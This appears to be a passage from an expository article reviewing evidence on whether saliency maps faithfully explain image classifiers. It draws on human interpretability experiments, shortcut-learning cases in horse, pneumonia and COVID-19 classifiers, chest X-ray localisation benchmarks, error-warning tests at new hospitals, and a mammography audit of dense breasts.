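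Both experiments used GoogLeNet, a small network by current standards. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more units, so each unit can respond to fewer unrelated things. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task of picking the strongly activating photograph for nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

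No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, participants' accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks. With optimised images it was lower for every network and tended to be lowest for the most accurate classifiers. Part of that decline may come from the visualisation method, whose settings researchers had tuned for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the diversity setting for each network but kept the rest of the method. The results with photographs don't depend on these settings, and they also showed no benefit from size.

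People did significantly better with optimised images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from an ordinary one, although photographs were still much more useful. This result is stronger evidence than the students' ratings of saliency maps, because it is based on what people could predict. Even with photographs, people did well only on easy comparisons, and their accuracy fell sharply when the two test images no longer came from the extremes of a unit's activation.

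### Task, training and display

Defenders of these methods can argue that a poor result reflects the experiment rather than the explanation, and the choice of task does matter. Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on huskies and wolves but did not help with foxes, and the plain gradient was much more useful for leaves than for huskies. A single experiment therefore cannot show whether saliency maps are useful in general.

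Accuracy also depends on how the images are displayed. When Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% with a photograph and 64% with an optimised image. Showing nine strongly and nine weakly activating images raised these figures to 91% and 72%. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiographers and students, reports less accurate diagnoses than expected and notes that participants viewed the images on personal devices rather than under clinical viewing conditions.

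*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, and for hiding the activation values the networks use to compare image parts. These objections concern the networks that explain their classifications by comparison with training images, so they don't affect the Grad-CAM results. Kim and colleagues had simplified these networks' explanations because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. Colin and colleagues object to such simplification, arguing that an experiment should also measure a method's complexity.

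Training is the least explored of the three. Participants in Kim and colleagues' Grad-CAM studies took about seven minutes on average, and those in Colin and colleagues' experiment took five to eight minutes. People who use a method every day might learn to read its maps better. General expertise in machine learning gave little advantage in the studies that measured it, but those specialists had not spent weeks working with the particular network either.

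The experimental set-up is a less convincing explanation for a method's poor results when an alternative does as well under the same conditions. The experiments tested prominent-object heatmaps and similar training images with the same task, practice and screen as Grad-CAM, and photographs under the same conditions as optimised images. A better design could still change the ranking of the methods, particularly if it used experts making real decisions. Kim and colleagues suggest giving bird specialists several explanation methods and observing which they choose to use, and why.

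## Saliency maps in medical imaging and in cases of shortcut learning

The strongest practical argument for saliency maps comes from classifiers that gave the right labels by relying on spurious cues, which researchers call shortcut learning. Experimenters have planted such cues on purpose, but in the following cases the cues got into the data by accident, and saliency maps helped researchers find them.

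### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises local patterns in several areas of the image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

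Lapuschkin and colleagues made saliency maps for both models with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The network's map marked the horse and rider, while on some photographs the older model's map marked the lower left corner, which contained a source tag with copyright information. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the collection came from an automatic search of the photo site Flickr, and that its organisers and users had overlooked the tags for years.

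The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture. The older model no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older model labelled the car a horse. These edits are better evidence than the map because they show directly that the tag changed the label.

The case gives only limited support to gradient maps, since the faulty classifier wasn't a neural network and the map wasn't a gradient. Lapuschkin and colleagues did compare LRP with plain gradients on networks that played Breakout. LRP marked the ball and, later in training, also the tunnel that the program had learned to dig through the bricks. The gradient was strongest around the ball rather than on it and did not respond to the tunnel. They explain that a gradient shows where the ball would have to be to change the network's output most,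 so it measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

People can also miss a shortcut when they look at maps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand, then grouped similar maps automatically using a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. The older model's horse maps fell into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, source tags in upright pictures, and source tags in wide pictures. The grouping also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when inspecting maps by hand. They had padded photographs to a square shape by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

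### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH could therefore predict the pneumonia labels well by recognising which hospital each image came from.

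Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to test whether a radiograph shows which hospital it came from. The network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Class activation maps highlighted the corners of the radiographs, especially a metal token that technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right side. Other parts of the image also indicated the hospital. On average, about 36 of the 49 cells in a map were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

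These maps explain the network that identified which hospital an image came from. They show that the cue was available in the images, but not that a pneumonia network used it. The evidence that one did came from changing the training data and testing at a third hospital.

Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases.

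| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network appeared to perform at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it performed elsewhere. The natural, unbalanced data showed the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.931 at the two hospitals combined and 0.815 in Indiana. A rule that ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, achieved an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH.

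Shortcut learning can occur even when a network is restricted to one hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department images from its inpatient images without error, and the two departments had different pneumonia rates. They used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

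### COVID-19 detectors

In the first year of the pandemic, many teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, point out that several of these networks were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. They trained networks in the same way, on 408 positive images, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

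Their saliency maps came from Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages the result over many baseline images, in this case radiographs of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked places where radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19: the letters that label the patient's left or right side, the arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

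DeGrave and colleagues tested two of the suspected cues. They first swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive image's fell by 5.63. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds at least as much. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

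The maps showed where the cues were but not always how they differed between positive and negative radiographs. To find out, the researchers trained generative networks to make negative radiographs look positive and vice versa. These networks altered the side markers and the brightness of the borders, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so they could have been using both real signs and shortcuts.

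The detectors lost about half of their predictive performance on radiographs from other hospitals, and the remaining performance may still have relied on shortcuts. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a shortcut based on either could go undetected in tests on outside data. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations are needed in addition to outside data.

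Other researchers took up that advice. *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* (2024) checks its networks with gradient maps of the kind Simonyan and colleagues introduced, and reports that the networks responded to nodules and to hazy areas typical of the disease. This result is encouraging, but the COVID-19 study that altered the markers and shoulders provided stronger evidence. Adebayo and colleagues had found that a hospital tag can stand out in a saliency map even when the network doesn't depend on it, and the same might be true of a nodule.

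### Maps compared with radiologists

Shortcut cases are successes that researchers chose to report, so they do not show how often a saliency map highlights the right place. Measuring that requires a large set of images on which experts have marked the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a set for ten findings on chest radiographs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree.

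Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion. They used two scores. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the brightest point of the map lies inside the reference outline. The other score, intersection over union, measures overlap:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

$A$ is the highlighted region and $B$ is the reference outline. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. A map can do well on one of the two scores and poorly on the other, since its brightest point may be correct even if the highlighted region is far too large. In one example, the map scored a hit with an overlap of only 0.078.

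Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121, a widely used convolutional network, generally did best. On average, its overlap was still 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions and tended to be larger for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Low resolution may be part of the reason. The Grad-CAM map had 14 by 14 cells and the radiographs were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered a square more than 140 pixels wide. But for consolidation (where part of the lung becomes dense) and atelectasis (where part of it collapses), the maps overlapped with the reference better than the second group of radiologists did.

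The network could classify a finding accurately and still produce a poor saliency map for it. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, it had an AUC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point was on the device in only 35.7% of cases.

### What a disagreement can mean

When a saliency map doesn't highlight the disease, the map may misrepresent the network, or the network may be using something else in the image. Zech and colleagues mention a case where the second explanation would be plausible. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a tube into the chest. Many radiographs labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a tube, which is easier to detect than the air. If a network uses the tube, a faithful map highlights the tube and scores badly against a radiologist's outline of the air.

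| | Map is faithful | Map is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the disease | The map marks the disease | The map may miss the disease, and a sound network looks faulty |
| Network uses a shortcut | The map marks the shortcut and reveals the fault | The map may miss both, or mark the disease and hide the fault |

Saporta and colleagues describe three of these combinations that can produce a poor score. They worry most that people will reject a sound network because of a bad map. Comparing a map with an expert's outline doesn't reveal which of the three caused the poor score, so they conclude that nobody should use saliency maps to judge whether a network relies on the right part of an image. The same problem limits what their benchmark can show about the maps, because it measures the network and the saliency method together.

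A saliency map can also mark the disease even if the classifier doesn't use it, either by chance or because the map marks the same prominent structures in every image. Checking whether the classifier uses the disease requires a second measurement that doesn't depend on the map, such as deleting the disease from the image and recording how the score changes.

### Can a map warn of a mistake at a new hospital?

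An imperfect map of how the network reached its prediction may still be useful to hospitals if a strange-looking map is a sign that the prediction is wrong. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues published a large test of this idea. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH radiographs and evaluated both on new patients at the NIH, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each combination of a radiograph and a possible finding counted as one decision, giving 303,768 decisions per network.

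The networks made enough errors for a warning to be useful. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and site. The thresholds for flagging a finding also transferred poorly to a new hospital. At Stanford, the DenseNet detected only 0.8% of the patients with oedema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42.4% at the NIH, although it still ranked patients with oedema well above the others.

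The maps were again much less accurate than radiologists at locating disease. Across 520 findings from the Stanford benchmark, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference region in 57.5% of cases for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked a single point. Accuracy varied widely between findings. The DenseNet's map located an enlarged heart in 96.4% of NIH cases, but thickening of the lung's lining in only 5.3% of Hanoi cases.

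A hospital can't compare a map with an expert's outline for every new patient, so Chapagai and colleagues needed a score that a program can compute without one. They used an automatic outline of the chest, $R$, and calculated what they call anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's values inside } R}{\text{share of the image's area inside } R}.$$

If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the map's total value, $E$ is 1.6. A uniform map has an $E$ of 1. If wrong predictions were based on tags, corners and other things outside the chest, their maps should have a lower $E$ than the maps for correct predictions.

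In general they did not. The table shows results for the DenseNet's flags. The first two columns of numbers give the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher score than a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 means the score is useless. Confidence here is the distance between the network's output and its threshold. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector that already used confidence and the agreement between predictions for the radiograph and its mirror image. The researchers had fitted the detector at the NIH, as a hospital with no labelled images of its own would have to do.

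| Site | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, the changes were all between 0 and +0.005. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, Chapagai and colleagues rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

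The loss in Hanoi occurred because the relationship between map concentration and error reversed. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be right. Results for SHAP and LIME changed in the same direction between these sites, so the reversal wasn't peculiar to Grad-CAM. LIME fits a simple model to the network's responses when parts of the image are removed.

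The cause of the reversal is less clear. Within a single type of finding, enrichment was close to useless at both sites, with typical values of 0.51 and 0.53, so much of the reversal probably comes from which findings the network flagged at each hospital and how often it was wrong about each. The NIH labels, which a program extracted from written reports, also contain mistakes, so some of the "false alarms" there may have been real disease.

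Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether fitting the detector to a hospital's own patients improved it. They found no clear gain for flags at any site, but for findings that the network had missed, local fitting raised the detector's AUC by up to 0.052. This analysis was exploratory. Local fitting also requires labelled images from the new hospital, which they would rather use to adjust the thresholds.

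A false positive can have a plausible map because something in the chest may resemble the disease. The DenseNet's class activation map adds up to the class score, apart from a constant, so it only shows how the evidence for that score is distributed over the image and doesn't independently check the diagnosis. Both networks' maps changed completely when the researchers randomised the final layer, so the maps passed the usual sanity check but still gave no useful warning.

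Enrichment is a crude summary, which is the main reason not to extend the result to every use of a map. A map that marks the wrong lung gets the same score as one that marks the tumour. The study also had no human readers, and a radiologist might notice something that a single number leaves out. The result is still strong evidence against the simpler idea that a map marking areas inside the chest suggests a trustworthy prediction.

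### Dense breasts

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026), a mammography audit, includes the kind of second measurement that the chest radiograph benchmarks lacked. Dense breast tissue and many tumours both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide tumours. If saliency maps were also worse for dense breasts, the patients whose images are hardest to read would get the least reliable explanations.

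Jaheen trained three types of convolutional network to tell malignant from benign lesions and made maps for 1,345 mammograms with cancer. In dense breasts, the peak of the Grad-CAM map was on or within 5 millimetres of the cancer in 44% of cases, compared with 58% in other breasts. A randomly placed point would have landed that close slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance hits can't explain the difference.

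A second score compares how bright the map is on the cancer and in the rest of the breast. If the cancer covers a share $a$ of the breast and receives a share $s$ of the map's total value, the score is

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{s/a}{(1-s)/(1-a)},$$

apart from a small correction that keeps it finite when $s$ is zero. A uniform map scores 0 whatever the size of the cancer. A cancer that covers 2% of the breast and receives 4% of the map's value scores about 1 bit, meaning that the map is about twice as bright there as elsewhere. The table gives the average for dense breasts minus the average for other breasts.

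| Method | Hits per 100 cancers | Brightness score, in bits | Brightness score after adjusting for the type of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Most of the adjustment comes from the higher share of calcifications, clusters of tiny specks, among cancers in dense breasts (58.7%, compared with 31.8% in other breasts). Across all the methods, scores were 1.81 bits lower on calcifications than on solid masses. After the adjustment, only the gap for occlusion was statistically significant, and it came mainly from one of the three networks. When Jaheen let the effect of case type differ between methods, all three gaps were about −0.2 bits and none was significant.

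Whether to make this adjustment is debatable. If dense tissue hides masses, radiologists will find fewer of them in dense breasts, and calcifications will make up more of the known cancers. The difference in case types would then be partly an effect of density. An analysis that adjusted only for factors that density can't influence left a gap of −0.51 bits for Grad-CAM. Patients with dense breasts get worse maps either way, and the disagreement is about the cause.

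Jaheen's controls help to separate the effects of the image, the saliency method and the classifier. A map that marks small bright spots without using a network scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the cancers there stand out less. This gap was smaller than for any of the three saliency methods, and the difference was clearest for occlusion. Maps from networks with random weights showed no gap, so the gap in the trained networks' maps didn't come from the saliency methods or the network's structure alone.

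The third control tested directly whether the classifier used the cancer. Jaheen filled in the cancer from the surrounding tissue, recorded the drop in the malignancy score, and subtracted the average drop from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The networks relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, both before and after adjusting for case type. A separate test removed the pixels that each map ranked highest or lowest and found that the maps identified pixels that mattered to the network in 94% to 99% of the images.

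So some of the maps that missed a cancer probably accurately showed what the network had used. Comparing the maps only with radiologists' outlines would have made these misses look like failures of the saliency method. The audit was limited to scans of old film mammograms in which a radiologist had already found a lesion, so it included no cancers completely hidden by dense tissue.

### Maps in commercial products

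Saporta and colleagues wrote that many of the large vendors of chest X-ray software used localisation methods to show users where a finding was. They also wrote that the norm in both research and industry was to apply a saliency method to a trained classifier, because expert outlines are expensive. But a box or coloured area in a product isn't necessarily a saliency map. The vendor could instead have trained a detector on outlines drawn by radiologists, in which case the output would be a prediction of where the disease is rather than an explanation of a classifier.

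People who call for explanations of AI decisions usually do not ask for heatmaps specifically. Chapagai and colleagues cite an international consensus guideline for trustworthy AI in health care that includes explainability among its six principles. Saporta and colleagues mention the argument that the European Union's data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Neither the guideline nor this argument shows that regulators require saliency maps or that a heatmap is an adequate explanation. Someone buying software that displays heatmaps would still need to ask how it produces them and what tests show that they reflect the classifier.

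Saporta and colleagues warn that a wrong map could encourage doctors to defer to a machine or make them distrust a correct prediction. In the experiment with neurosurgeons, adding a map to the prediction gave no significant benefit over the prediction alone. Chapagai and colleagues recommend that hospitals reset a network's thresholds on local patients and use its confidence to monitor errors. In their data, keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of false alarms by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site. Selecting the DenseNet's flags by enrichment instead of confidence lowered that share by about 6 points in Hanoi but raised it by about 1 point at the NIH.
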